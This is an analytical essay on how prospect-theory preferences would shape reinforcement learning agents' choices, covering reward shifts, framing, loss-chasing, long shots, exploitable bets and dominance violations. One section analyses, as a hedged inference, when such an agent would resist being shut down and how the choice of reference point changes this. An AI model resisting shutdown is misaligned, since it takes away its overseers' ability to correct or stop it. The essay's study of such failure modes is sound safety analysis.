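For an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, the zero of the reward scale usually doesn't matter. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) explains that adding the same constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Designers can use such shifts to their advantage. In the paper's toy example, a negative shift helped the agent learn much faster.

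The same adjustment can change what a CPT agent does. Suppose an agent chooses between two policies over ten steps. One always earns 100 in total, and the other has an even chance of earning 190 or nothing. With zero as the reference point, the agent takes the sure 100. The designer then subtracts 20 from the reward at every step. The safe policy now yields −100 for certain, while the risky one yields −10 or −200. The safe policy is still 5 points better on average, but its CPT value is −129 and the gamble's is −117, so the agent switches to the gamble.

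The CPT value lacks translation invariance, meaning that adding an amount to every outcome does not simply add that amount to the value. This happens because CPT treats gains and losses, measured from a fixed zero, differently, and because its value function is curved. Ramasubramanian and colleagues attribute it to the distortion of probabilities, but distortion alone is not enough to cause it. The pessimistic curve from the Safety Gym experiments also distorts probabilities, and a constant shift in the returns changes its score by exactly that constant.

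Risk-neutral agents have a related weakness if their actions affect how long they keep collecting rewards. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) study a theoretical agent that knows exactly how its environment works. They define its death as the point after which it receives no more observations and takes no more actions, and show that this is equivalent to receiving zero reward forever. The agent therefore avoids certain death if all rewards are positive, but seeks death as soon as it can if they are all negative, because zero is then the best result. CPT agents are unusual because a shift in rewards can change their choices even when every episode has the same length.

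Rewording the description of outcomes can have the same effect as changing the numbers. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) gives a well-known example in which people choose between two programs to fight a disease expected to kill 600. Program A saves 200 people for certain, and program B has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. When the experimenters described the results as deaths, with 400 dying under program A, 78% chose the gamble. An agent with the 1992 parameters would also gamble if it counted deaths as losses, but would choose program A if it counted lives saved as gains. Whoever wrote the description could therefore change the agent's choice. Language models may behave differently. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) finds that the newest ones are mostly close to risk-neutral on even bets,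 but calls for fuller tests of framing.

### If shutdown counts as a loss

The reference point could matter most when people want to turn an agent off or replace it. This is an inference from the formulas, not an experimental result. Suppose an agent expects to collect a certain amount of reward and treats that amount as its reference point. If it is shut down early, it loses 100 of that reward. If it resists, it loses nothing if it succeeds and 200 if it fails, perhaps because its operators also undo some of its earlier work.

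With the same numbers as in the bet above, a risk-neutral agent would resist shutdown if it had a better than 50% chance of success, and the CPT agent would resist with a chance of only 37%. If the agent already regards shutdown as a sure loss, loss aversion has no effect on the choice, and convexity favors resistance. The usual hope that a loss-averse agent would be afraid of the consequences of failure is therefore mistaken in this case.

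The conclusion reverses if the designer makes shutdown the reference point. Complying then has a value of zero, successful resistance is a gain of 100 and failed resistance is a loss of 100. The CPT agent would resist only if it had at least a 79% chance of success, which is a much better safeguard than risk neutrality.

This argument assumes that the agent plans beyond the moment of shutdown, counts the rewards it would miss, and has some way of resisting. An agent that measured outcomes only against the reward it had already collected would not treat shutdown as a loss. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that existing arguments for expecting agents to resist shutdown need substantial further assumptions and evidence, and the same caution applies here.

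### Whether people chase losses

The evidence is mixed on whether people gamble to win back losses, so a machine that did so might not be copying them. *Effects of surrounding positive and negative experiences on risk taking* summarizes experiments from 1990 in which Thaler and Johnson found that people took more risk after a gain. They called this the house money effect, after gamblers who feel they are playing with the casino's money. After a loss, people mostly took less risk, but they were more willing to gamble when a bet offered a chance to win back what they had lost.

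*The Realization Effect* (Imas, 2016) offers an explanation for these conflicting reactions. People avoid risk after a realized loss, meaning one where the money has changed hands, but take more risk while the loss exists only on paper. In CPT terms, paying the loss closes the mental account and moves the reference point to the person's current wealth. Until then, the reference point stays at their earlier wealth, and they still hope to get back to it.

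In *Closing a mental account*, Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber (2020) repeated the main experiment with 203 participants. Each could bet up to €2 on each of four rolls of a die, with a one-in-six chance of winning seven times the stake. After the third roll, the experimenters settled accounts with one group and left the other group's gains and losses on paper. Among participants who had lost, those with paper losses bet 16 cents more on the last roll than those with realized losses. This difference was not statistically significant, and it was smaller than the 38 cents found in the original study. Participants did bet less after a realized loss, but Merkle and colleagues could not confirm that they bet more after a paper loss.

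Two more experiments, with 304 participants in all, used bets with symmetric outcomes and bets with a likely small win and an unlikely larger loss. Whether losses were realized made no significant difference, and participants did not chase them. People seem to chase losses only when a bet offers a small chance of a large win. The stakes may also have been too low to provoke chasing, but a CPT agent that kept its reference point from before the loss would accept a symmetric bet at any scale, so it would chase losses more readily than these participants did.

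Outside the laboratory, *How Do Prior Gains and Losses Affect Subsequent Risk Taking?* examines individual bets on horse races. Bettors took less risk after losing, although they still preferred to break even. Wanting to break even therefore doesn't always lead people to take riskier bets.

Other evidence does show people chasing losses. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2025) compared people's plans with what they went on to do, using brokerage records and experiments. People planned to stop after losses and keep going after gains, but they chased their losses and cut their gains short. More of them were willing to take a risk when they could commit to their plan in advance, which suggests that at least some did not want to chase losses. A designer who copies people's choices would therefore copy behavior that some of those people would rather prevent.

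### Fixing the reference point or the curve

Designers can avoid loss-chasing because they choose both the reference point and the value function. The simplest remedy is to reset the reference point to the agent's present position before each choice, much as settling accounts seems to do for people. An agent that has lost 100 then demands a possible gain of 274, rather than 74, before it will risk another 100. The drawback is that the agent ignores how much it has already lost, so after a long run of small losses it is only as cautious as it was at the start, even if its budget is nearly gone.

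Another option is to set the reference point so low that the agent almost never falls below it. The agent then stays in the concave part of the curve, but ordinary setbacks count only as smaller gains, so it gives up the main benefit of loss aversion. As the table above shows, an agent that is 1,000 above its reference point will risk 100 for a possible win of 140. Most of the remaining caution comes from probability weighting.

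The designer could also remove the convexity by making the value function a straight line on each side of zero, with a steeper slope for losses, but the agent would still gamble if it kept the 1992 weighting curves. Those curves give a 50% chance of a loss a weight of only 45%, so the agent would prefer a 50% chance of losing 200 to a sure loss of 100. To prevent this, the designer would also have to make the agent use the true probabilities.

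With both changes, an agent at its reference point will risk 100 only for a possible win of at least 225. When it is behind, it is neutral towards bets that could at most bring it back to that point and wary of bets that could take it higher. This seems to be the safest of these designs, but it lacks the curvature and probability weighting, so a designer could no longer defend it as a faithful copy of human risk attitudes. It is an ordinary expected-utility agent with a kink in its utility curve, and it still depends on someone putting the kink in the right place.

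### Gambling without human-like preferences

Replacing CPT with risk neutrality would not eliminate desperate gambles either. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, show that the threat of termination can produce them in an agent that maximizes its total reward. Their agent has a budget that rises and falls with its rewards, and the process stops when the budget reaches zero. The agent therefore can't lose more than it has left, but the person it works for may have to bear the rest of the damage.

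In their example, an AI assistant is talking to someone with limited patience. A satisfied user is worth 10 points, a neutral one 1, a dissatisfied one −20 and a very dissatisfied one −100. The assistant can ask for more detail, which always leaves the user neutral. It can give a moderate answer, which satisfies the user 90% of the time and leaves them dissatisfied the other 10%. Or it can give an extremely detailed answer, which satisfies the user 95% of the time and leaves them very dissatisfied the other 5%.

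The table shows the value of each action when one round remains and the assistant has 10 points of goodwill left. Jarne Ornia and colleagues give the averages. The CPT values use the 1992 parameters and take no change in goodwill as the reference point.

| Action | Average, full losses | Average, losses capped at 10 | CPT value, full losses | CPT value, losses capped at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
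| Ask for detail | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Moderate answer | 7 | 8 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Detailed answer | 4.5 | 9 | −8.4 | 4.1 |

When the assistants bear the full losses, the risk-neutral one gives the moderate answer and the CPT one cautiously asks for more detail. With losses capped at 10, both choose the detailed answer, the only one that can cause the worst outcome. CPT's caution doesn't protect against that outcome here because the cap removes the large loss before loss aversion or probability weighting is applied.

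Besides the cap, the agent is influenced by the fact that running out of budget ends its chance of future rewards. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that an agent with a small budget and little time left can turn to risky actions, whereas one with a small budget and a long future tends to protect its survival. With a large enough budget, the agent simply maximizes its average reward. In one of their simulations, the agent stopped choosing the risky action when its horizon grew from 100 to 200 steps. They call an action risk-seeking if the agent picks it for its good outcomes and ignores how bad the others could be. This is different from having a convex utility curve, but capping the losses has a similar effect to such a curve because it flattens the payoff below a certain point.

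The two problems call for different remedies. A higher penalty on the worst outcome can deter a CPT agent that is behind, because it refuses the gamble once the possible loss exceeds 245. The penalty has no such effect on the assistant under a cap, which would give the detailed answer even if a very dissatisfied user meant losing 1,000 points instead of 100. Jarne Ornia and colleagues suggest rewarding a safe alternative instead. Here that means raising the reward for a neutral user, which works because asking for detail and giving the detailed answer have no possible outcomes in common. If every available action could lead to the harmful outcome, changing the rewards might not prevent it.

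These results assume a perfectly rational agent with a single resource and known probabilities, so they don't show how often real systems would behave this way. Still, they show that a test of a CPT agent needs to compare it with a risk-neutral agent under the same budget. Otherwise, researchers could attribute gambles to human-like preferences when the budget caused them.

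## Rare events: guarding against disasters and betting on long shots

Advocates of CPT agents mainly want them to guard against rare disasters, and probability weighting makes an agent do that. Suppose an agent faces a 1% chance of losing $1,000, a risk that costs $10 on average. The 1992 curve for losses gives that chance a weight of 4.0%, so the agent will pay up to about $25.50 to remove the risk. A risk-neutral agent would pay no more than $10.

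The curve for gains overweights unlikely windfalls in the same way. A ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100 is worth $1 on average, but the agent gives that chance a weight of 5.5%, so if it holds the ticket, it won't sell for less than $3.72. Loss aversion helps only if the agent has to buy the ticket, because the price is then a loss whenever the ticket doesn't win. This lowers the most it will pay to $1.56, which is still more than the ticket's average value.

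Ebert and Strack prove in *Until the Bitter End* that, at any level of wealth, a CPT agent will accept some small bet that loses money on average, provided that its probability weighting is strong enough relative to its loss aversion. These bets combine a small chance of a larger gain with a large chance of a small loss. They calculate that the chance of winning can be as high as 7.2% if the value function is nearly straight over small stakes. With the 1992 exponent of 0.88, the limit is about 3.8%.

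### Larger and rarer outcomes

The effect becomes stronger as outcomes become more extreme. Suppose a prize of X dollars has a chance of 1/X, so that the gamble pays $1 on average whatever X is. For very small probabilities, the denominator of the weighting function is close to 1, so w⁺(p) is about p^0.61 and w⁻(p) is about p^0.69. The CPT value of the prize is then roughly:

(1/X)^0.61 × X^0.88 = X^0.27

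For a loss of the same size and probability, it is roughly:

−2.25 × (1/X)^0.69 × X^0.88 = −2.25 × X^0.19

Both results grow with X because the value exponent, 0.88, is larger than either weighting exponent. The value function slightly discounts larger outcomes, but the weighting function more than offsets this by inflating their small probabilities. Each time the outcome becomes ten times larger and ten times rarer, the value of the prize rises by 86% and the weight of the loss by 55%. If the agent used true probabilities with the same value function, the exponent on X would be 0.88 − 1 = −0.12, so larger, rarer outcomes would matter slightly less.

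The table applies the full 1992 formulas to outcomes that are each worth $1 on average, so a risk-neutral agent would price them all at $1.

| Amount and chance | Most it pays to avoid the loss | Least it accepts for a ticket it holds | Most it pays for a ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100, 1 in 100 | $2.55 | $3.72 | $1.56 |
| $1,000, 1 in 1,000 | $4.39 | $8.11 | $3.26 |
| $10,000, 1 in 10,000 | $7.29 | $16.76 | $6.69 |
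| $1 million, 1 in a million | $19.74 | $69.30 | $27.58 |

A designer might welcome an agent that pays nearly $20 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 million, but the same agent would pay more than $27 for a one-in-a-million chance of winning that amount. In practice, the long shot might be an untested plan with a very large payoff or an attempt to control more resources.

As probabilities shrink, the weight on a gain grows relative to the weight on an equally likely loss, so loss aversion eventually stops protecting the agent. Consider a bet with equal chances of winning and losing the same amount, and otherwise no change. The agent declines if each chance is 1%, but accepts if each is below about 1 in 26,000, however large the amount, because the gain's weight is then more than 2.25 times the loss's. This reversal comes from the small difference between the weighting exponents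 for gains (0.61) and losses (0.69), at probabilities far below the range in which Tversky and Kahneman claimed a good fit. With equal exponents, the agent would decline at any probability. Still, a designer who copied the published numbers would build an agent that accepts a very small chance of disaster for an equal chance of an equally large gain.

### The St. Petersburg gamble

The comparison of exponents also revives the St. Petersburg paradox, one of the oldest puzzles about risk. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if heads comes up on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the average payoff, so the average is infinite, yet people will pay only a modest sum to play. The usual explanation, which goes back to Bernoulli in 1738, is that each extra dollar adds less utility as wealth grows. An expected-utility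 agent with the utility function x^0.88 would value the gamble at about $16.

Blavatskyy, in *Back to the St. Petersburg Paradox?*, shows that this explanation fails under CPT with the usual parameters. A prize of 2^n dollars has decision weight w⁺(2^(1−n)) − w⁺(2^(−n)), which for large n is proportional to 2^(−0.61n). The prize's value is 2^(0.88n), so its contribution to the total is proportional to 2^(0.27n). Each further toss therefore adds about 21% more than the one before, so the total grows without limit.

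Nobody can really offer a gamble with an infinite average payoff. Excluding such gambles is enough to keep every value finite for an expected-utility agent with a concave utility curve, but *Cumulative prospect theory and the St. Petersburg paradox* (Rieger and Wang, 2006) shows that it isn't enough under CPT. In one gamble of the kind the paper uses, the prize is at least $1, and the chance that it exceeds x dollars is x^(−1.2). The gamble pays $6 on average, but with the 1992 parameters its CPT value is infinite, so the agent would pay any price to play. If the same amounts are losses, the value is minus infinity, and the agent would give up any sum to avoid a loss that averages $6.

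Rieger and Wang prove that every gamble with a finite average has a finite CPT value if the value exponent is smaller than the weighting exponent, for gains and losses separately. Only two of the eight studies in Blavatskyy's table satisfy this condition for gains. Kaivanto (2008), in *Alternation bias and the parameterization of cumulative prospect theory*, also notes that most experimental estimates violate it. In Imai and colleagues' more recent pooled averages, the exponents are nearly equal, so the condition holds narrowly for gains but fails narrowly for losses. An agent with those parameters would still overweight long shots, but making the payoffs larger and rarer would hardly change their appeal.

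CPT values can't be infinite if the return has an upper and a lower limit, as it does in many reinforcement learning tasks, or if extreme returns become exponentially less likely, as in a normal distribution. But the growth in the table continues up to whatever limit the task imposes. Rieger and Wang also warn against relying on well-behaved gambles when the problem is to find the best distribution of outcomes, because the search may lead to one with infinite value. A reinforcement learning agent does this kind of search, since each policy it considers produces a different distribution of returns.

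### Selling bad bets to a CPT agent

Someone who understands these preferences can profit from them. Azevedo and Gottlieb (2012), in *Risk-neutral firms can extract unbounded profits from consumers with prospect theory preferences*, show that a firm can design gambles that consumers accept and that earn the firm arbitrarily large average profits. The conditions for this result hold for virtually all the formulas researchers use for prospect theory. They also show that for any gamble there is another that both the firm and the consumer prefer, so standard models of monopoly and competition have no equilibrium.

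The gambles can be simple. *Risk Robust Mechanism Design for a Prospect Theoretic Buyer*, by Liu, Miller and Psomas, reports that Azevedo and Gottlieb need only a bet on a single coin flip. The paper also gives a short proof of a similar result for agents with a linear value function and a single weighting curve. The seller finds one bet that the agent accepts even though the agent loses on average, then multiplies all the amounts by the same factor. The agent's valuation of the bet grows by that factor, so the agent still accepts, and the seller's profit grows in proportion.

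This also works with the 1992 parameters, because the value function has the same exponent for gains and losses. The agent will pay $1.50 for a 1% chance of $100, losing 50 cents on average. If the seller multiplies every amount by a million, both sides of the agent's comparison grow by the same factor. The agent will therefore pay $1.5 million for a 1% chance of $100 million, losing $500,000 on average, even if the seller tells it the true odds.

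The result assumes that the seller can offer any stakes and that the buyer can pay. Hinnosaar (2016), in *On the impossibility of protecting risk-takers*, points out that when buyers have limited budgets, the seller's profit is limited mainly by those budgets. A spending limit would therefore cap the losses of an agent that shops or trades, but the agent might still lose much of what the limit allowed. The scaling argument also assumes that the agent judges each bet on its own and takes its current wealth as the reference point.

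Liu and colleagues call the unlimited profits absurd and conclude that the theory needs restrictions on either the weighting function or the deals a seller may offer. They prove that under one restriction on deals, the seller can't earn more from a buyer who distorts probabilities than from a risk-neutral one. Under this restriction, the price is fixed and chance decides only which bundle of goods the buyer receives, from a series in which each bundle contains the one before. People presumably have other defenses against absurd bets, such as suspicion of the seller, but an agent that simply maximizes CPT value has none unless its designer adds them.

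Rules against gambling may not be enough. Hinnosaar describes an auction with no lottery in which the highest bidder wins and the losers pay nothing. The winner also pays nothing if the second-highest bid is below a threshold, but pays a very large sum if it is above. To a bidder who doesn't know the other bids, this is a gamble. Hinnosaar shows that auctions like this can earn unlimited profits when buyers become risk-seeking for very large losses. CPT agents meet that condition, as do agents whose utility has a lower limit.

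### Repairs and their costs

One repair is to change the weighting function. The 1992 curves are infinitely steep at zero, so there is no limit to how much they can inflate a small probability. They multiply a one-in-a-million chance by about 219 for a gain and 72 for a loss. Rieger and Wang suggest a curve with a finite slope, which in its simplest form is:

w(p) = (4 − 4b)p³ − (6 − 6b)p² + (3 − 2b)p

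Here b, a number between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the distortion. Values of b near 1 leave probabilities almost unchanged. This curve never inflates a probability more than threefold, and every gamble with a finite average has a finite CPT value under it.

But it also removes the protection against very rare disasters. With b = 0.5, it roughly doubles small probabilities, too little to offset the flattening of the value function for large losses. If the other parameters keep their 1992 values, the agent will pay only 33 cents to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 million, whereas a risk-neutral agent will pay $1. For an almost certain gain of $1, it will also accept a one-in-a-million chance of losing up to about $1.19 million. With the original curves, it would refuse to risk more than about $20,000.

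The repaired agent is therefore vulnerable to a different kind of bad bet, which nearly always pays a little and very rarely loses a fortune. A seller could again multiply the amounts without limit. This fits Hinnosaar's observation that Rieger and Wang's proposals do not solve the problem Azevedo and Gottlieb found.

A second fix is to limit the value function so that no outcome counts for more than a fixed amount. This makes long shots less appealing, but it is dangerous for losses because the agent treats a loss at the limit the same as one ten times larger. The AI assistant with capped losses had the same problem, although its cap came from its budget rather than its preferences.

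Treating gains and losses separately seems more promising. A designer could use true probabilities and a limited value function for gains, but keep the inflated probabilities for losses. The agent would still guard against rare disasters without overpaying for long shots. The pessimistic weighting in the Safety Gym experiments was also one-sided, and it worked better there than the human parameters. But the agent would no longer copy people's attitude to windfalls, and it would still overpay for protection. Anyone who could create a small risk and charge the agent for removing it could profit. With the 1992 curve for losses, they could charge more by making the threat larger and rarer.

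### Disasters that begin with misperception

Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, see the way people treat rare events as a cause of disasters, not a protection against them. They argue that black swans, which are rare events with very serious consequences, can occur even in an unchanging environment, because people misjudge how likely an outcome is and how bad it would be. A common explanation for black swans is that the environment changed in a way nobody could predict.

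Their main example is Lehman Brothers, which went bankrupt within 72 hours. They say that the bank's capacity to absorb losses stayed the same during that time and only investors' perception of it changed. They also cite the 1961 death of Victor Prather, who had tested a space suit on a high-altitude balloon flight. After landing in the ocean, he opened his helmet to breathe fresh air, then slipped into the water and drowned when his suit filled. These cases illustrate the hypothesis but do not test it, because it is easy to identify a misjudged risk after a disaster.

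Lee and colleagues use CPT's two functions to describe such misjudgments. They formally define a black swan as a combination of a situation and an action for which a person underestimates the loss by more than some large constant and gives the event no weight, although it has a small chance of happening.

The 1992 parameters do not fit this definition well. They make a loss count for less than its face value only if it exceeds about 861 units, so whether the first condition holds depends on whether the designer measures losses in dollars or cents. The second condition cannot hold for an agent that knows the true probabilities, because the 1992 curve gives every possible loss some weight and gives rare losses more weight than their probability. Lee and colleagues instead assume a curve for losses that shrinks small probabilities. Yet in their insurance example, most people pay $15 to avoid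 a 1% chance of losing $1,000, which fits a curve that inflates small probabilities.

Three of Lee and colleagues' theorems concern when a distorted view of the world changes the best policy. One shows that it never does in a problem with only one step. The proof assumes that each action has a fixed reward, so the agent only has to choose the largest. The value function keeps rewards in the same order, and probability weighting has no effect because the step involves no gamble. If the insurance decision were a single step with the uncertain loss inside it, a risk-neutral agent would decline to pay $15 to avoid an average loss of $10, but an agent with the 1992 parameters would pay. The theorem therefore gives little support to their suggestion that short horizons may reduce the influence of human irrationality.

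The second theorem extends the result to longer problems with only two states (situations the agent can be in). Its proof assumes that rewards come only at the last step, so earlier actions affect only the chance of ending in the better state. A higher chance is better under any weighting function that increases with probability. The argument fails if an action immediately reduces the reward. The insurance example needs only two final states, one with the loss and one without, but the buyer pays the premium first. The agent then has to compare the premium with the reduction in risk, and probability weighting can change its decision.

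Lee and colleagues prove that, in a problem with three states and two steps, the best policy can change even if the agent sees all the rewards correctly. For example, suppose the final states are worth 0, 2 and 100 points, and the agent can either get 2 points for certain or take a 1% chance of 100 and otherwise get 0. The long shot is worth only 1 point on average, but the 1992 weighting values it at 5.5, so the agent takes it. The third state makes this possible because the agent can trade a middling outcome for a gamble between the best and the worst.

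More data would not correct the error. Another theorem in the paper shows that a person's estimate of a policy's value converges to the distorted value as experience accumulates. Under certain conditions, the gap between the distorted and true values can't shrink below a positive minimum. Lee and colleagues therefore want algorithms that correct the two functions, whereas advocates of CPT agents want to copy them. Which approach is safer depends largely on how people weigh rare losses, because an agent that copies people will be careful if they inflate small chances of disaster but will ignore those chances if they do.

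### Odds that people learn for themselves

People sometimes give rare events too much weight and sometimes too little, depending partly on how they learn the odds. The students who supplied the 1992 parameters were told the probability of every outcome. People who learn odds from experience often give rare events too little weight, a difference that psychologists call the description–experience gap. Lee and colleagues give the example of workers in dangerous jobs who have never seen an accident and may underestimate the chance of one. News reports can have the opposite effect, since people who hear about plane crashes but not about all the safe flights may overestimate the risk of a crash.

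Part of the gap comes from small samples. Someone who observes twenty trials of a 1% risk has an 82% chance of never seeing the bad outcome. If they assume that what they have seen is all that can happen, they give the risk no weight, as in Lee and colleagues' definition of a black swan.

This makes "human-like" ambiguous for a reinforcement learning agent, which also learns from experience. If a designer copied the choices people make when told the odds, the agent would give up too much both to guard against disasters and to bet on long shots. If the designer copied the choices people make after learning the odds from experience, the agent might neglect both disasters and windfalls. The second option is arguably closer to the agent's situation, but it would defeat the purpose of preventing rare disasters.

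An agent with the 1992 parameters may also behave partly in the second way because of how it learns. If it estimates CPT value from separate batches of 30 episodes, a 1-in-1,000 disaster doesn't occur in most batches and gets no weight in them. In a batch where it occurs once, it gets a weight of 8.6%. Averaged over all batches, the disaster's weight is about 2.6 times its true probability, compared with 8.4 times if the agent applied the weighting curve directly to the true probability.

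With batches of 30, the factor for a one-in-a-million disaster is still about 2.6, compared with 72 when the agent uses the true probability. For a one-in-a-million windfall, it is about 3.2 instead of 219. Small batches therefore limit the overweighting of rare events, much as Rieger and Wang's curve does. An agent that plans with a model of the world, and can assign probabilities to events it has never seen, would overweight rare events by the full amount the 1992 curves imply. Two agents with the same CPT parameters could respond very differently to the same risk, depending on whether they calculated its probability or estimated it from samples.

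## What the theory guarantees: never choosing a plainly worse gamble

A CPT agent may overpay for long shots, but it will not choose a gamble that is stochastically dominated by another on offer. One gamble dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every payoff level, and a higher chance for some level. Anyone who prefers more money to less should therefore choose the dominating gamble, whatever their attitude to risk. The 1979 version of prospect theory allowed violations of dominance, which the 1992 version, CPT, rules out.

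Dominance can be hard to spot. In a 1980s experiment, Tversky and Kahneman offered 124 people two lotteries. Lottery A had a 6% chance of winning $45, a 1% chance of winning $30 and a 3% chance of losing $15. Lottery B had a 7% chance of winning $45, a 1% chance of losing $10 and a 2% chance of losing $15. Both paid nothing the rest of the time.

| Chance of ending with at least | Lottery A | Lottery B |
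|---|---|---|
| $45 | 6% | 7% |
| $30 | 7% | 7% |
| $0 | 97% | 97% |
| −$10 | 97% | 98% |
| −$15 | 100% | 100% |

Lottery B dominates, yet 58% chose A, which has two ways to win and only one way to lose. One participant in ten played the chosen lottery for real money. Another 88 people all chose B when they saw the same lotteries as colored marbles, laid out so that B paid at least as much as A for every color.

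### The flaw in the 1979 theory

The original prospect theory can reproduce the mistake because it weights each outcome's probability separately. Applying the 1992 curves this way gives the two chances of winning in lottery A weights of 14.4% and 5.5%, or about 20% together, while the single 7% chance in lottery B gets only 15.6%. Lottery A scores higher, at 3.2 compared with 2.3 for lottery B.

The error grows with the number of outcomes, as in the earlier example with twenty prizes. Even a gamble with a 10% chance of each of ten prizes, from $91 to $100 in $1 steps, scores as highly as a sure $194.

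The 1979 theory dealt with this by assuming that people discard visibly dominated options before they evaluate the rest. A designer could program the same check into an agent, but it would miss options that are almost dominated. For example, the agent might have to choose between the ten-prize gamble and a gamble with a 99.9% chance of $190 and a 0.1% chance of $90. Neither dominates, because the second gamble could pay $90 and the ten-prize gamble never pays less than $91. Both would pass the check, and the formula would then choose the ten-prize gamble, even though it can't pay more than $100.

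### Why cumulative weights remove it

The proof uses the earlier formula for the CPT value C(X), where u⁺ is the value of a gain and u⁻ is the size of the negative value of a loss. Suppose gamble B dominates gamble A.

1. For every payoff t, P(B > t) ≥ P(A > t).
2. The value function rises with the payoff, so for every z, P(u⁺(B) > z) ≥ P(u⁺(A) > z) and P(u⁻(B) > z) ≤ P(u⁻(A) > z).
3. The weighting functions rise with probability, so both inequalities still hold after weighting.
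4. Adding up over all z, B's gains count for at least as much as A's and its losses for no more. Therefore C(B) ≥ C(A).

With the 1992 functions, which rise everywhere, B's value is strictly higher. Separate weighting fails because it uses the probability of each exact outcome, and a dominating gamble may have fewer distinct prizes. Under CPT, the agent values the ten-prize gamble at about $95 and chooses correctly between the lotteries, scoring A at 2.4 and B at 2.6. In this choice it behaves less like a person than an agent built on the 1979 theory would. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that the 1992 version can no longer explain why people choose lottery A.

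The proof has conditions that a designer could break. The weighting curve must always rise, but the 1992 formula's curve doesn't when its parameter c is below about 0.28. At c = 0.25, a 2% chance gets a weight of 10.6% and a 20% chance gets 9.8%, so the agent would prefer the smaller chance of the same prize. The values must also be finite. An agent that gives the St. Petersburg gamble an infinite value would be indifferent between it and the same gamble with $100 added.

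The guarantee also covers only how an agent ranks gambles, and training may not find the gamble the agent ranks highest. Lepel and Barakat prove that their learning method approaches a policy that small adjustments no longer improve, but a very different policy might still be better. The auction bidders that offered more than an item was worth to them chose dominated gambles, even though their designers had trained them with CPT.

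### Preferring more spread

Most choices between a safe option and a risky one involve no dominance, so the guarantee does not determine which one an agent picks. For example, a sure $50 has the same average payoff as a gamble with a 90% chance of $45 and a 10% chance of $95. An agent with the 1992 parameters values the gamble as highly as a sure $54, so it prefers the riskier option.

The reversed gamble pays $55 nine times out of ten and $5 otherwise. It has the same average and standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) as the original, but the agent values it at only $39. An expected-utility agent with a concave curve would take the sure $50 over either gamble. The CPT agent responds to whether the rare outcome is unusually high or unusually low, and it can seek out risk without ever violating dominance.

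### Two choices that add up to a bad one

An agent can still violate dominance when it makes more than one choice. The following example adapts one from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981), with the figures recalculated for the 1992 parameters. The agent faces two choices at once, and the two gambles are independent.

| Choice | Sure option | CPT value | Gamble | CPT value |
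|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | Win $249 | 128.4 | 25% chance of winning $1,000 | 126.9 |
| Losses | Lose $750 | −762.5 | 75% chance of losing $1,000 | −615.2 |

An agent that judges each choice on its own (narrow bracketing) takes the sure gain and the risky loss. Together they give it a 25% chance of winning $249 and a 75% chance of losing $751. The two options it rejected would have given it a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so they dominate the chosen pair by a dollar.

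With the 1992 parameters, the agent narrowly prefers the gamble to the original sure gain of $240, because it takes the sure gain only at about $246 or more. But the agent can lose much more than a dollar. If the sure gain is $246 and the sure loss only $588, it still makes the same two choices and ends up $166 worse off than with the rejected pair, whatever happens. Loss aversion does not affect either choice.

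People make the same mistake. Of the 150 students who answered the original question, 73% chose the dominated pair. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 86 others the combined outcomes, nobody chose it. *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2009) repeated the experiment in London with the amounts scaled down to a few pounds. Among 53 participants playing for real money, 28% chose the dominated pair, compared with none of the 45 who saw the options combined. In a representative American survey with hypothetical stakes of up to $1,000, 66% chose the dominated pair, compared with 6% of those who saw the options combined.

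Combining the options helped less in another of their examples, where 29% of survey respondents still chose the dominated pair. Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation for this.

They also prove that the problem extends far beyond CPT. Their theorem concerns the risk premium, which is a gamble's average payoff minus the sure amount the agent finds equally good. Suppose that adding a fixed sum to every payoff of a gamble changes this premium. Someone can then offer the agent two choices, each between one version of the gamble and a sure amount. The sure amount is just large enough for the agent to accept where the premium is higher, and just small enough to refuse where it is lower. Reversing both choices would leave the agent with the same risk but more money, and the gain can be almost as large as the difference between the premiums.

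In the example, the risky loss is the risky gain with $1,000 subtracted from each payoff. The agent's premium is about $4 for the gain and −$162 for the loss, which gives the $166 difference. Under expected utility, an agent avoids the problem only if it is risk-neutral or has constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), meaning that its attitude to a gamble doesn't depend on its wealth.

### Agents that handle many separate tasks

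An agent that books travel, buys supplies and negotiates contracts may bracket narrowly, treating each job as a separate problem with its own reference point. Rabin and Weizsäcker point out that one bad pair is enough to make the whole set of choices dominated, though they do not measure how often dominated combinations arise in practice. An agent with 100 tasks has 4,950 pairs. Someone who controlled the offers could also create bad pairs deliberately and collect the difference.

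A more capable agent would not necessarily choose better. Education and mathematical skill made no significant difference to how often survey respondents chose dominated pairs. A machine could easily add up the outcomes, but an agent whose objective scores each task separately has no reason to do so.

The same problem arises when several agents work for one owner. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) considers a bank where one employee trades futures and another chooses insurance for the building. Their choices concern independent risks, but the bank bears the total. It proves that, under mild conditions, their separate choices are sure to avoid a dominated total only if both employees rank gambles by the same measure. Under that measure, the value of two independent gambles together must also equal the sum of their separate values.

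CPT valuations do not add up in this way. With the 1992 parameters, the agent values the risky gain above at $246 and the risky loss at −$588. These sum to −$342, but the agent values the two gambles together at −$381. Two CPT agents with identical settings could therefore harm their owner without either making a mistake by its own standards. If each agent works for a different person, nobody bears the combined outcome, and the objection is much weaker.

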